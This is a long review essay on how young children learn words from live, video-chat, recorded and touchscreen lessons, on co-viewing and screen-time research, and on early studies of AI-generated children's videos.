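A live lesson and a recorded one differ in many ways at once. The live teacher is a solid person, she may smile more, and she may repeat a word when a child looks lost. If children learn more from her, any of these could be the reason. A yoked control narrows this down by showing one child a recording of another child's lesson:

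1. An experimenter teaches one child over video chat, and the researchers record her.
2. A second child watches the recording. This child also sees her on a screen and hears the same words equally often.
3. Her pauses, smiles and answers fit what the first child did, so for the second child they come at the wrong moments.
4. Both children take the same test. If only the first has learned, the words, the pictures and the friendly manner were not enough.

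In a study published in 2014, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn new verbs from a person in the room, a person on video chat, or a yoked recording, according to SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013).

According to Lovato and Waxman, the experimenter in the live and video-chat groups first called the child by name and played with them for a while. She then taught four invented verbs by doing each action and talking about it. "Meeping", for example, meant turning a toy. In the test, two clips from a *Sesame Street* video for babies played side by side, one showing an action she had taught and the other a different action. A voice asked "Where is meeping?", and the researchers measured where the child looked.

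Children in the live and video-chat groups looked longer at the right action, and the two groups did equally well. Those who had watched the recording showed no sign of having learned the verbs. The successful children also recognised the actions when different people performed them, so they had learned more than how one experimenter looked performing them.

Eye contact may be part of the explanation. Roseberry (2011) used the same three conditions in a doctoral thesis, *Blicking through video chats*, and found that where children looked during the live and video-chat lessons predicted how much they learned, especially when they looked at the teacher's eyes. But attentive children may both look at faces more and learn words faster, so this doesn't show that eye contact caused the learning.

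The study had only about a dozen children per group. The video-chat children had both their lessons and their test on a screen, so they never had to apply a verb to something in the room. *Toddlers’ Word Learning from Contingent and Non-Contingent Video on Touchscreens* (Kirkorian, Choi and Pempek, 2016) points out that the speaker in a yoked recording gives the child wrong information, such as another child's name. The recording may fail to teach because it is confusing, and not only because it doesn't respond. A children's programme avoids that problem, since its host talks to any viewer. The experiment shows that a responsive screen can teach verbs to two-year-olds, but comparing it with a yoked recording probably understates how much they can learn from ordinary television.

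### Earning a toddler's trust through a screen

In the hidden-toy experiments in *Young children's use of video as a source of socially relevant information* (Troseth, Saylor and Archer, 2006), 2-year-olds found the toy more often if they had first played with the experimenter over a two-way video link than if they had watched a recording of her playing with someone else. *Let's Chat*, a later paper from the same group, describes what that play involved.

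The experimenter on the video could see and hear the children. For five minutes, she chatted with the parent while the child listened, played "Simon Says" with the child, and talked about things like a recent birthday or the family pet. She also told the child to look for a sticker in a box under the child's own chair, which a recorded host could not know about. After that, children used her directions about as well as if she had been in the room.

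Troseth's explanation is that toddlers know television has little to do with the room they are in. In Vanderbilt University's *Video wasted on toddlers, unless it’s interactive* (2006), she said they were much more likely to dismiss information from a video that did not interact with them. On this view, the five minutes of play mattered because they gave the children a reason to believe the woman. This fits an experiment described in *Let's Chat*, in which infants who had first met an unresponsive person on video later reacted less to someone trying to interact with them over a live link.

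Younger children also notice whether a person on a screen responds. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* cites research in which infants of 6 to 12 months smiled and looked at their mothers as often during peekaboo on video chat as in person. *Preschoolers Benefit Equally From Video Chat, Pseudo-Contingent Video, and Live Book Reading* (Gaudreau, King and colleagues, 2020) summarises a study by Myers and colleagues (2017) in which children aged 12 to 25 months had six sessions with a researcher on a tablet, either by video chat or as recordings. Those on video chat more often acted in time with her, for example by waving when she waved, and were more likely to prefer her to a stranger afterwards. Among children of 22 to 24 months, those on video chat also did better on word-learning tests.

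The conditions favoured word learning. The first session was a call between two rooms in the laboratory, and the other five were calls to the child's home over two weeks. Each word came up 18 times, and the children held real objects like the ones the researcher was naming, so they did not have to work out that an object on the screen and one in the room shared a name.

### When a responsive speaker was not enough

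*Let's Chat* tested responsiveness without this preparation. The researchers assigned 176 toddlers, aged about 24 or 30 months, to four groups, in which the speaker was either in the room or on a screen and either responsive or unresponsive. A responsive speaker used the child's name and waited if the child's attention wandered. An unresponsive speaker smiled and talked on a fixed schedule, whatever the child did.

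The word was harder to learn than in most such studies. The speaker showed the child two unfamiliar objects, a mop holder and a ceramic hook. She put one in an opaque bucket and the other in a transparent bin, then looked into the bucket and said things like "I see a modi!" The child had to work out from the speaker's gaze that the word meant the hidden object. Another researcher, who did not know the right answer, then asked the child four times to pick the modi from two objects. A child who guessed would get two right on average.

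| Speaker | Correct out of 4, 24 months | Correct out of 4, 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.6 (better than guessing) | 3.1 (better than guessing) |
| In the room, unresponsive | 2.0 | 3.0 (better than guessing) |
| On video, responsive | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| On video, unresponsive | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Neither the 24-month-olds nor the 30-month-olds reliably learned the word from video, even when the speaker responded. The 30-month-olds learned more from a person in the room than from video, and whether the speaker was responsive made no reliable difference. Among the 24-month-olds, only those with a responsive speaker in the room did better than guessing, but the differences between the four groups could all be due to chance.

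With 22 children in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of responsive video. At 30 months, children who watched responsive video scored about half a point higher on average than those who watched unresponsive video, which is consistent with a small benefit. Attention doesn't explain the results, since children in every group watched at least 82% of the demonstration on average, and those who watched more did not learn more.

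The researchers suggest several reasons why earlier studies had found a benefit. Their speaker did not play games with the children over the link first. She said the word only four times, while the children in the Roseberry study heard each verb 12 times. The test used real objects, some in a different colour from those in the lesson. The researchers also collected the data before internet video calls were common, so the children had never used them, but nearly all watched television every week.

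These explanations came after the results, and any of them could be right. The most plausible is that toddlers need time to discover that a person on a screen is responding to them, and a few words addressed to them by name don't give them enough. In that case, responsiveness is useful mainly because it helps a child connect what is on the screen with the room around them, and other ways of making that connection should help too.

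### Tapping a screen

Touchscreens respond to a child, but usually only by moving a video along. In a computer game that Lovato and Waxman describe, children of 2½ and 3 pressed the space bar to see where characters were hiding. They were then as good at finding the characters in a real room as children who had watched the hiding through a one-way mirror, and better than children who had only watched a recording of the game. This suggests a child can benefit from controlling a video even if no person responds.

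Kirkorian and colleagues tested this with 116 toddlers aged about 24 to 36 months. On a tablet, an actress opened four boxes and showed what was in each, calling one object "the toma". For one group, the video played without stopping. For another, it paused until the child touched the screen anywhere. For the third, it paused until the child touched the box that the actress was about to open. All the children were then asked to pick the toma from four real objects, so they had a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly.

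| Children who chose the toma | 23½–27½ months | 27½–32 months | 32–36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video played on | 23% | 75% | 69% |
| Touch anywhere to continue | 23% | 62% | 75% |
| Touch the right box to continue | 58% | 33% | 77% |

Touching anywhere on the screen did not help at any age, so activity and excitement alone don't seem to help. Having to touch the right box may have helped the youngest children by directing their attention to it, but children of about 30 months did worse with the same requirement. When asked for the toma, some of them pointed towards the covered tablet, as if the word referred only to the picture.

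The groups were small, with 12 to 15 children each. The youngest group's advantage was seven successes out of 12 against three out of 13, which was not quite statistically significant. Only about half of those seven passed a stricter test, in which they also had to give the name "modi" to a different object, so the children who learned may have linked the word to the object only loosely.

Choi, Kirkorian and Pempek (2021), in *Touchscreens for Whom?*, looked for an explanation in working memory. They showed 134 toddlers a cartoon bear that hid behind one of four objects on a tablet. For some, the bear hid only after they touched it. The children then looked for a bear sticker on a felt board with the same layout. To measure working memory, the researchers hid stickers in six of eight boxes, rotated the boxes between searches, and counted how often a child opened an empty one.

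Overall, touching made no difference, and about half of the searches in each group were correct on the first try. Touching had little effect at any age on children with strong working memory. Among children with weak working memory, it made the youngest do worse and the oldest do better. This is nearly the reverse of the age pattern in the word-learning study, where the youngest benefited.

The three-way pattern is tentative. The researchers added age to the analysis after looking at a plot of the data, and they say that their sample was too small and the study should be repeated. They suggest that the demands of the task may explain why touching helps at different ages in different studies, but one or both patterns might also be partly due to chance.

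In Ackermann, Lo and colleagues (2020), *Word learning from a tablet app*, toddlers learned words better when they had no control over which object was named. A child in the active group chose one of two pictures of unfamiliar objects, then heard its invented name five times. An age-matched child in the passive group saw the same pictures for the same length of time and heard the same names, but the app made the choice. The lesson in this yoked control suited the passive child as well as the active one. It never included another child's name or an answer to another child's remark, so it avoided the main problem with yoked recordings of conversations.

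Among 130 German-speaking children aged 2 to 4, those who chose what to see did worse than those in the passive group at tapping the object that went with a name. A smaller experiment with 32 Malay-speaking children had the same result, but found no difference when the researchers measured where children looked instead of what they tapped. Choosing may have used up attention that the children needed to learn the words. Letting a child choose what to see therefore does not guarantee better learning, and could hinder it.

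The kind of test can also affect the results of social lessons. In Bannard and Tomasello (2012), *Can We Dissociate Contingency Learning from Social Learning in Word Acquisition*, 24-month-olds pointed to the right object only if they had heard its name during an interaction. When the researchers measured looking instead, the children looked at the right object either way. Children may form a loose link between a word and an object without interaction, but need interaction to use the word when somebody asks them a question.

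### What an adult beside the child adds

Interactive features can get in the way of an adult who is sharing a book or video with a child. Lovato and Waxman describe a study of electronic books with buttons and sounds, in which parents talked less about the story and more about the child's behaviour, for example telling the child to stop pressing buttons. In a second study, 3-year-olds understood more of a story from a paper book than from an electronic one, but 5-year-olds understood both almost perfectly.

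Researchers call watching a video together co-viewing. *Coviewing supports word learning from contingent and non-contingent video* (Strouse, Troseth and colleagues, 2018) compared the effect of a responsive person on the screen with that of a parent in the room. The 88 children, all 30 months old, first spent time with an actress on video, who either responded to them over a live link or appeared in a recording. Their parents either joined in with her requests, to show the child how to react, or sat out of sight. The children then watched her name an object, and the researchers tested them with real objects.

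Both the live link and the parent's example made children interact more with the actress, but only the parent's example helped them learn the word. The parents were not teaching the word, but Strouse and colleagues think they may have shown the child that what happened on the screen was meant for someone in the room. *Let's Chat* cites a simpler version, in which more toddlers learned the word if a parent just pointed out that the objects on television were the same as those in front of them.

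How much young children learn from a video depends partly on what the adult watching with them does. *Scaffolding Attention and Partial Word Learning Through Interactive Coviewing of Educational Media* (Neuman, Samudra and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which some parents learned to pause a video and ask open-ended questions. Their children gained more vocabulary and understood more than children whose parents paused the video only to direct the children's attention to the screen. In a 1984 study, 3- and 4-year-olds learned more letters and numbers from *Sesame Street* when an adult asked them to name what they saw and told them whether they were right than when the adult sat silently beside them.

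An experiment by Neuman and colleagues shows that co-viewing may add little when a programme repeats new words often. They showed 83 preschoolers from low-income families two cartoon stories of nine and a half minutes, one with an adult and one alone. The adult followed a script, pointing at the screen or repeating a word ("Oh wow, it's a cube!"). An eye-tracker showed that children paid more attention to the objects being named when the adult was there. But the adult helped them to say new words only if the programme used those words three or four times. When a word came up eight times or more, children learned about as much alone.

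The benefit also depends on age and on how well the adult's remarks fit. In the study by Hermesch and colleagues, 15-month-olds remembered less when a carer made scripted comments. Infants that young may have trouble following the video and the adult's speech at the same time, whereas a four-year-old can use a remark to find the right part of the picture.

### Programmes that pause for an answer

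Some programmes for preschoolers imitate conversation. Characters in *Blue's Clues* and *Dora the Explorer* look into the camera, ask a question and wait. The characters can't hear the child, but Troseth told Vanderbilt University there was good evidence that these programmes can help children's mental and language development.

Gaudreau and colleagues tested this kind of pause with 58 four-year-olds. An experimenter read each child a picture book about a beaver in person, on video chat or in a recording. In all three versions she asked the same ten questions, such as "What do you think the beaver's going to do?" In the recording, she paused for about six seconds after each question and then gave a reply that would fit almost any answer. After asking about the child's favourite colour, for example, she said that she liked that colour too, whether or not the child had answered.

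Children who heard a story live, over video chat or in a recording did about equally well on six tests of vocabulary and understanding. They retold about 20 details after the live reading, 16 after the video chat and 19 after the recording, a difference that could be due to chance. All three groups did better than 11 children who took the tests without hearing the story. Children answered the recorded reader less often than the live and video-chat readers, so they apparently noticed that she was not listening, but this did not affect what they learned.

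The experiment had only about 20 children per group, so it would have missed a small advantage of live reading. Its results also don't apply to toddlers, for whom the video deficit is larger. But the results show that a four-year-old can learn a story from a well-made recording that doesn't respond, perhaps because thinking about a question helps even if nobody hears the answer. Practice may help too. Gaudreau and colleagues cite a study in which 3- and 5-year-olds who had seen *Blue's Clues* before answered its characters more often than those who had not.

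Toddlers can also learn from an exchange between other people. In *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* (O'Doherty, 2009), 64 toddlers watched a woman name an object, either in the room or on video, while speaking to the child or to another adult. In both settings, children were more likely to learn the word when they listened to the adults' conversation than when the woman addressed them directly. This suggests that a response to the child may not be essential, and that toddlers may learn from a recording of people responding to each other.

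A familiar face may help as well. Tsuji, Mazuka and Swingley cite a study in which children learned words better from unresponsive video when it showed their mother instead of a stranger. Responsiveness seems to be one of several things that can make a video meaningful to a toddler, which would explain why it helps in some experiments and not others.

### Characters that answer

A video call requires a person at the other end, but software can also listen to a child and reply. *A Perspective on Building Ethical Datasets for Children's Conversational Agents* treats listening, pausing and responding to a user's words as a form of social contingency, even when a program does them. A synthetic voice assistant can therefore respond to a child's question, while a recording of a real grandmother reading a story cannot.

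Children seem willing to accept an artificial partner. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, children aged four to six preferred to get scientific information from voice assistants rather than from other children in one experiment, which involved 143 children, and rather than from classroom teachers in another. They also trusted the assistants' explanations more. Both experiments measured preference and trust, which are not the same as learning, and trust can be a disadvantage if an assistant gives a wrong answer.

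In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling*, a social robot told young children a story and asked them questions about it. Afterwards, the children identified four of six target words on average, and older children tended to identify more. That average doesn't show how many of the words the children already knew, or whether the robot's questions helped them more than the story did.

These results are only a rough guide to AI characters in videos. A robot is a solid object in the room, so learning from it avoids one of the difficulties that toddlers have with screens. A voice assistant has no body, and four-year-olds are already fairly good at learning from recordings. To find out whether an AI character's replies help, researchers could use a yoked control, in which one child talks with the character, another watches a recording of that conversation, and both take the same test. If the first child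 learned more, the replies would explain the difference, because the character would be equally artificial in both cases.

### What responsiveness means for the example clips

Like almost all recorded video, the clips of the hatching horse and the diving giraffe don't respond to the child watching. The research on contingent interaction therefore gives reason to expect a toddler to learn more from talking with someone than from a generated clip, but no reason to expect the clip to teach less than a human-made recording with the same pictures and words.

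Generated clips might be different if they had fewer of the features that partly make up for a lack of response, such as questions with pauses, people talking to each other and familiar characters. Some of these take time. A six-second pause like the one in the beaver story would fill a fifth of a 30-second clip. But short human-made videos have the same constraint, and longer generated ones could easily include pauses.

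Tapping a thumbnail or swiping to the next clip gives a child some control over a feed, but it probably doesn't make watching anything like a conversation. In the studies of tablets, touching the screen anywhere to continue a video did not help toddlers learn, and choosing which object to hear about made them do worse.

An adult can make up for what the clip lacks by asking what the giraffe is doing or which letter is on the screen, and by correcting the letter if it is wrong. The studies of co-viewing used educational programmes, so it is uncertain how much this would help with nonsensical clips. When a new clip starts every half minute, the child also has little time to answer unless the adult pauses the video, as the parents who asked open-ended questions did.

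## What children learn of language from video, and the talk it replaces

Video can affect a child's language in two ways. The child may learn words from it, correctly or incorrectly, and watching may replace talk with adults. A clip may teach a three-year-old the word "giraffe" but replace a conversation that would have taught more, while one that teaches nothing does little harm if the child would otherwise have sat in silence. Most studies measure one of these effects or the two combined.

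### Mandarin from a person and from a DVD

Young babies can hear the differences between the speech sounds of all languages, but between 6 and 12 months they get worse at telling foreign sounds apart. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether about five hours of Mandarin would reverse this decline in American 9-month-olds, and whether the babies had to hear it from a person in the room.

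In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 32 babies to hear Mandarin or English. Each baby came to 12 sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. Native speakers read picture books aloud, played with toys, looked the babies in the eye and called them by name.

The test used two Mandarin syllables that differ only in how quickly the opening consonant reaches its loudest point. One syllable played over and over, and when it changed to the other, a baby who turned towards the sound saw a mechanical toy, such as a bear beating a drum. On about half of the trials nothing changed, so guessing would give a score of 50%:

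score = (% of changes noticed + % of non-changes ignored) ÷ 2

The Mandarin group scored 66% and the English group 57% (*d* of about 1.2), although only 21 of the babies finished. The Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. They took the test between 2 and 12 days after the last session, and those who waited longer did no worse.

In the second experiment, other babies either watched the same four speakers on DVD, filmed in close-up with the same books and toys, or heard only the sound. Both groups heard about 50% more speech than the live group, with the same share of test syllables, but neither did better than the babies who had heard only English.

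The babies who watched DVDs also paid less attention than those in the live sessions. On a five-point scale, observers rated attention at 3.5 in the live Mandarin group, 2.8 in the video group and 1.5 in the sound-only group. Attention can't be the whole explanation, since the video group paid much more attention than the sound-only group but learned no more. But the researchers did not randomly assign babies to live or recorded sessions, and the live sessions also included physical toys and sometimes other babies.

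The result is about speech sounds, and babies can still learn some things from recorded speech. Kuhl and colleagues note that infants learn patterns from recordings of a few artificial syllables. They think a live person's gaze and attention make a difference with real speech because it is much harder, with tens of thousands of syllables from several speakers.

### A month with a baby video

Judy DeLoache and colleagues tested word learning from video in *Do Babies Learn From Baby Media?* (2010). Children aged 12 to 18 months who watched a popular DVD at home several times a week for four weeks learned no more of its words than a control group. The children who learned most had no video. Their parents tried to teach them the same words during everyday activities.

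The study also found that parents who liked the DVD often thought their children had learned more from it than the tests showed. This is a reason to be careful with enthusiastic reviews of children's videos, and with studies that rely on parents to report both viewing and vocabulary.

Another randomised trial reached a similar result with a *Baby Einstein* video. According to NEJM Clinician, 88 Californian children aged 12 to 25 months either watched the video at home five times every two weeks for six weeks or did not watch it. Researchers tested them every two weeks on 30 simple words from the video. Medical Xpress' *Infants do not appear to learn words from educational DVDs* (2010) reports no evidence that the viewers learned those words or improved in general language. Children who had started watching *Baby Einstein* earlier had lower language scores, but this is a correlation, because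 their families had chosen when to start.

Both trials are good evidence that one-year-olds learn few or no words from such videos. The viewers also did not fall behind the children who didn't watch, but any effect of video replacing talk could take longer than six weeks to appear.

### When children begin to learn words from video

The results begin to change around the second birthday. *Raising the Child*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment that taught children aged 15 to 24 months new words, either through an adult or *Teletubbies*. Children under 22 months learned no words from the programme. In the tablet study by Kirkorian and colleagues, children of about 2½ usually picked out the "toma" after an ordinary video, while those around their second birthday were only guessing.

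Deborah Linebarger and Dale Walker published a study in 2005 that looked at individual programmes. They followed 51 children from about 6 to 30 months of age, and parents reported every three months on what the children watched. At 30 months, the links between viewing and language differed from programme to programme:

| Programme | Vocabulary | Spoken language |
|---|---|---|
| *Dora the Explorer*, *Blue's Clues*, *Arthur*, *Clifford*, *Dragon Tales* | Larger | Stronger |
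| *Barney & Friends* | Smaller | Stronger |
| *Sesame Street* | No link | Weaker |
| *Teletubbies* | Smaller | Weaker |
| Disney films | No link | No link |

The programmes in the top row all tell simple stories, and in two of them the characters ask the viewer questions. That fits the experiments on comprehensible stories and on programmes that pause for an answer. But with so few children and so many comparisons, some of the links are probably due to chance. Parents who put on *Blue's Clues* may also talk to their children differently from parents who put on something else.

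The result for *Sesame Street*, which is made for preschoolers, probably has more to do with age than with the programme. The evidence on *Barney & Friends* supports this. *Multimedia Input and Bilingual Children's Language Learning*, a 2020 review, cites a study in which preschoolers gained vocabulary after watching ten selected episodes of the programme.

There is little doubt that children can learn words from video from the age of three. *Exposure to Language in Video and its Impact on Linguistic Development*, a 2024 review of 93 studies of children aged 3 to 11, describes many experiments in which children knew more of the target words after viewing than before. Some of these experiments included a comparison group that saw the same video with the target words edited out, which is a strong design because it holds the pictures, story and viewing time constant.

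In the meta-analysis by Jing and colleagues that EdCentral summarises, the gain of 0.30 in experiments would put the average child in the video group at about the 62nd percentile of the comparison group. The children were 40 months old on average, so the figure doesn't apply to infants. Jing and colleagues also left out studies in which an adult or another child helped, so the figure is a fair estimate for a preschooler watching alone. This is consistent with the video deficit, because a child can learn more from a video than from no lesson and still learn less than from a person.

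Among adults, the advantage of a live teacher can reverse. Martin, Underwood and Molinaro (2019), in *I'm Doing Better on My Own*, had 36 Spanish students learn rare English words from a teacher. The students remembered 33% of the words when she taught on video and 21% when she taught in person. A second experiment had the same result. The reason may be that being watched makes a difficult task harder.

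### The dispute over baby videos and vocabulary

The claim that baby videos harm language comes largely from a single survey, reported in *Associations between Media Viewing and Language Development in Children Under Age 2* (Zimmerman, Christakis and Meltzoff, 2007). In February 2006, the researchers telephoned 1,008 parents of children aged 2 to 24 months in Washington and Minnesota. They compared how much the children watched with the children's scores on a standard vocabulary checklist, which the parents filled in. They converted each score to a percentile, the child's position among children of the same age in a national sample.

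Among 384 infants aged 8 to 16 months, each daily hour of baby videos was associated with a vocabulary score 17 points lower (confidence interval 8 to 26). For a typical child, that is six to eight fewer words out of the 90 on the list. Reading to the child every day was associated with a score 7 points higher. No other kind of programme had a reliable link with vocabulary, and baby videos had none among children aged 17 to 24 months. But the checklist counted words understood for infants and words spoken for toddlers, so the difference between the age groups may partly come from the measure.

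Few infants watched for an hour a day. The average was nine minutes, which at the same rate would correspond to a score about 2½ points lower.

Zimmerman and colleagues offered three explanations. Parents who were worried about a child's slow speech might have bought the videos to help. Busy or inattentive parents might use videos more, talk to the child less, and know fewer of the child's words when asked. The third possibility was that heavy viewing did harm. The University of Washington favoured this last explanation in the title of its press release, *Baby DVDs, videos may hinder, not help, infants' language development* (2007). In the release, Zimmerman said that nobody knew for sure that the videos were harmful, but that "the best policy is safety first".

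In 2014, the psychologists Christopher Ferguson and Brent Donnellan reanalysed the same data and found no consistent link between baby videos and vocabulary. Since the children and the answers were the same, the difference came entirely from the analysis. Zimmerman (2014), in *Where's the Beef?*, a critical reply, lists where the two analyses parted:

| Choice | Original analysis | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
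| Vocabulary | Percentile for the child's age | Raw score |
| Viewing | Hours a day | Square root of hours a day |
| Other factors allowed for | One set of child and family characteristics | A different set |
| Simple correlations, with no other factors allowed for | Little weight | More weight |

The choice between raw scores and percentiles matters because of age. Even if baby videos had no effect, heavier viewers would seem to have better language in the raw data, because a 15-month-old knows far more words than a 9-month-old and also tends to watch more. A statistical model can adjust for age, but the usual adjustment wrongly assumes that vocabulary grows by the same amount every month. Any age effect that remains makes the videos look better than they are. Zimmerman argues that the reanalysis has this bias. He is right in principle, but his reply does not include a model that lets vocabulary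 grow along a curve, which could have settled the point.

Taking the square root shrinks the differences between heavy viewers, so that going from no viewing to one hour a day counts as much as going from one hour to four. Zimmerman objects that this distorts a variable that parents reported in hours, and so hides a real effect. But a straight line that falls 17 points an hour would put an average infant who watched about four hours a day, as two in the survey did, below the bottom of the percentile scale. Any true relationship must therefore flatten out somewhere.

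Neither set of choices is absurd, so a correlation that depends on them is weak evidence of harm, and its disappearance in the reanalysis is equally weak evidence of safety. Zimmerman himself says that neither article definitively answers whether baby videos help or hurt. The randomised trials are more useful because they don't depend on such choices, and they found neither a benefit nor a loss.

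### Amount and content point in opposite directions

Pooling many surveys averages out the quirks of any single one, but it can't remove a bias they share. *Associations Between Screen Use and Child Language Skills* (2020), a meta-analysis by Sheri Madigan and colleagues, combined 42 studies of 18,905 children up to age 12. It reports correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link.

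| What the studies measured | Studies | Correlation with language skills | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of screen time | 38 | −0.14 | −0.18 to −0.10 |
| Television on in the background | 5 | −0.19 | −0.33 to −0.05 |
| Educational programmes | 13 | 0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Watching with an adult | 12 | 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.24 |
| Starting to use screens later | 4 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

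All of these links are small. Hours of screen time account for about 2% of the differences in language between children, a figure that comes from squaring the correlation.

The negative association between hours of viewing and children's language is compatible with the positive one for educational programmes. Long viewing may take time from talk while a good programme teaches words, and the same child can experience both. Family background could also produce both associations without any effect of screens, because parents with more education may limit viewing, choose educational programmes and talk more.

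Educational content seems to matter less for the youngest children. In *Is screen exposure beneficial or detrimental to language development*, Xie, Lu and Lin (2024) pooled 28 studies of children up to age three. More screen time again went with weaker language skills, but educational programmes had no reliable link with those skills. One would expect this if most children under two learn few words from any programme.

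Individual studies are less consistent. Guellai and colleagues describe one in which 2-year-olds who watched more educational children's programmes knew more letters, numbers and colours at ages 3 and 4, while heavy viewers of programmes for a general audience later understood fewer words. Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite another in which watching children's programmes was associated with weaker language in infants and toddlers, but watching adult programmes was not.

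The 2026 review *Associations Between Early Screen Exposure and Neurocognitive Outcomes in Children* found that children aged two to five who spent more time watching screens tended to have weaker language skills. The link was more consistent for speaking than for understanding. Some links shrank or disappeared once researchers allowed for parents' education, family circumstances and reading at home.

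*Videos and Vocabulary*, a 2025 study by Kucker, Barr and Perry, examined which words toddlers know as well as how many. Toddlers who watched more video knew relatively fewer names for body parts and relatively more words for people and furniture. Children learn words like "elbow" while getting dressed or having a bath, so the pattern is consistent with video replacing some hands-on talk. The finding is only a correlation, though, and how many words a child knows may matter more than which ones.

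### Measuring the talk that screens replace

Researchers measure displaced talk directly by having children wear a recorder all day and using software to count the words adults say near them. Dimitri Christakis and colleagues used this method in 2009 with 329 children aged 2 months to 4 years. Each hour of audible television was associated with about 770 fewer adult words, fewer sounds from the child, and fewer conversational turns between child and adults.

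Brushe and colleagues (2024) recorded 220 Australian families every six months while the children were between 12 and 36 months old. The largest differences appeared at 36 months, when each extra minute of screen time went with 6.6 fewer adult words and 1.1 fewer conversational turns. The 3-year-olds had an average of 172 minutes of screen time a day, so the figure for a day is:

6.6 words × 172 minutes ≈ 1,135 fewer adult words a day

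The confidence interval for the per-minute figure is 1.5 to 11.7 words, so the daily figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 260 to 2,000. At the central estimate, a 30-second clip would be associated with about three fewer words, and an hour of clips with about 400 fewer. Christakis and colleagues' per-minute estimate is about twice as high.

The child would not necessarily hear 1,135 more words with the screen off. Parents who are tired, ill or working may talk less and also put on a video, and they might not talk much more without it. Some families may be quieter and also watch more. A loud television can also keep the recorder from picking up speech, which would exaggerate the difference.

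The speakers in the Mandarin experiment did almost nothing but talk to babies, and they produced about 110 syllables a minute. A minute of screen time replaces only 6.6 words, far less talk than a minute of reading or play contains, because for much of an ordinary day nobody is talking to the child. The loss would be greatest when a video replaces a bedtime story or a meal together, and smallest when the parent is cooking and the child would have played alone.

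Some evidence for cause and effect comes from the laboratory, where researchers can switch the television on and off. According to Guellai and colleagues, parents say less to 12- and 24-month-olds, and in less varied ways, while a programme for adults is on. Children under two are exposed to about 5½ hours of background television a day, by an estimate that Fitzpatrick and colleagues cite.

That evidence concerns television that distracts the parent, while a generated clip on a phone mostly occupies the child. No recorder study has distinguished between these effects, or between generated videos and others. As far as anyone knows, a minute of nonsensical video displaces about as much talk as a minute of *Blue's Clues*, though *Blue's Clues* may teach a preschooler something. Generated clips would displace more talk if their number or autoplay led children to watch longer.

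### What generated clips change

For word learning, several features of generated clips could matter. Research has dealt with some of them only indirectly:

| Feature | Closest evidence | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic voice | Infants can tell synthetic syllables apart and find patterns in synthetic speech | Partly, but not for learning real words from video |
| Word that doesn't match the picture | Toddlers heard a new word while the wrong object was in view | Partly, but not with generated clips |
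| Wrongly drawn picture of the right thing | None | No |
| Garbled letters | A trial of products that teach babies to read, with correct letters | No |
| Too short for repetition | Experiments on how often a word has to occur | Partly, but not with 30-second clips |

A synthetic voice is probably not an obstacle in itself. The Mandarin test used computer-generated syllables, and babies who had learned from real people could apply what they had learned to those syllables. In an experiment by Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), 8-month-olds picked out invented words after listening to a speech synthesiser for two minutes. Modern generated voices sound much more natural.

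The style of speech may matter more than its source. People talking to babies use a higher pitch and exaggerate the differences between sounds. Kuhl and colleagues list this style and the variety of speakers among the likely reasons the live sessions worked. A generated voice could imitate this style, or it could read a nursery rhyme in the tone of an advertisement. Researchers would have to compare a generated narrator with a recorded human one, using the same script and pictures.

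The closest evidence on mismatched words and pictures comes from *Let's Chat*. Toddlers who heard a new word on video while the wrong object was in view did no better than guessing when asked for the right one. They don't seem to have learned the wrong meaning either, because they would have done worse than guessing if they had attached the word to the object they could see.

Generated clips might be more misleading, because usually nobody on the screen looks at the thing being named. Infants can learn to link a word with an object just from repeatedly hearing the word while seeing a picture of that object alone, according to research that *Let's Chat* cites. A clip that showed a cow every time a voice said "horse" might therefore teach the wrong word. Books and conversation would probably correct the mistake for a common animal, but the clip might be the child's only source for the name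 of an animal that the family never talks about.

A different problem arises when a video names an object correctly but draws it wrongly. A toddler who hears "horse" while seeing a horse with two arms has to recognise a real horse later without them. Toddlers can connect the word with simple line drawings and soft toys, so the arms may make little difference, but nobody has tested this.

Garbled letters in a video can mislead a child only if the child learns letters from video. *Can babies learn to read?* (2014) randomly assigned 117 infants aged 9 to 18 months to use a best-selling baby reading product, which included DVDs, flashcards and word books, or to go without it. The babies who used it did not learn to read, though some of their parents were very confident that it worked. If months of correct letters taught babies so little, a few seconds of wrong ones will hardly confuse them. Preschoolers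 are more vulnerable because they do learn letters from *Sesame Street*. A four-year-old just beginning to recognise letters could learn the wrong shape or name for one.

For children over two, the length of the clips could matter most through its effect on how often words are repeated. In the experiment by Neuman and colleagues, preschoolers who watched a cartoon alone learned the words it used eight times or more about as well as children who watched with an adult. But the one-year-olds in the baby-video trials learned none of the words, even after seeing them many times over several weeks.

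A 30-second clip can repeat a word eight times, about once every four seconds, if its maker plans for it. But a song may repeat the wrong word. In a typical verse of "Old MacDonald", the singer names the animal once and makes its noise about eight times, so a child who watches the hatching horse clip once hears the word "horse" only once. A child who asks to watch the clip repeatedly hears the word more often, but a child who is shown a new clip every half minute may not hear it again that day.

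## Studies of generated videos themselves

Research on AI-generated children's videos is recent. In most studies, researchers count the videos or ask adults to judge them, and very few have shown them to children.

### How common the videos are

New York Times reporters watched videos from channels such as CoComelon, *Bluey* and Ms. Rachel in a private browser to see what YouTube recommends after young children's programmes. They then scrolled through the recommended Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, for 15 minutes at a time. They checked each video by eye and also used an AI detector. Lajka reports that in one session, after CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to have AI-generated visuals.

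That figure describes a single session. A 15-minute session fits only about 30 clips if each lasts 30 seconds and plays to the end, so another session could easily have given a different share. The reporters also looked mainly at Shorts, because most AI tools produce short videos by default, so the share across all of YouTube is probably lower. People tend to leave out these limits when they repeat the figure. At the Brookings webinar *Behind the Screen* (July 2026), for example, Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay said that 40% of the videos recommended after popular preschool shows contained generated content.

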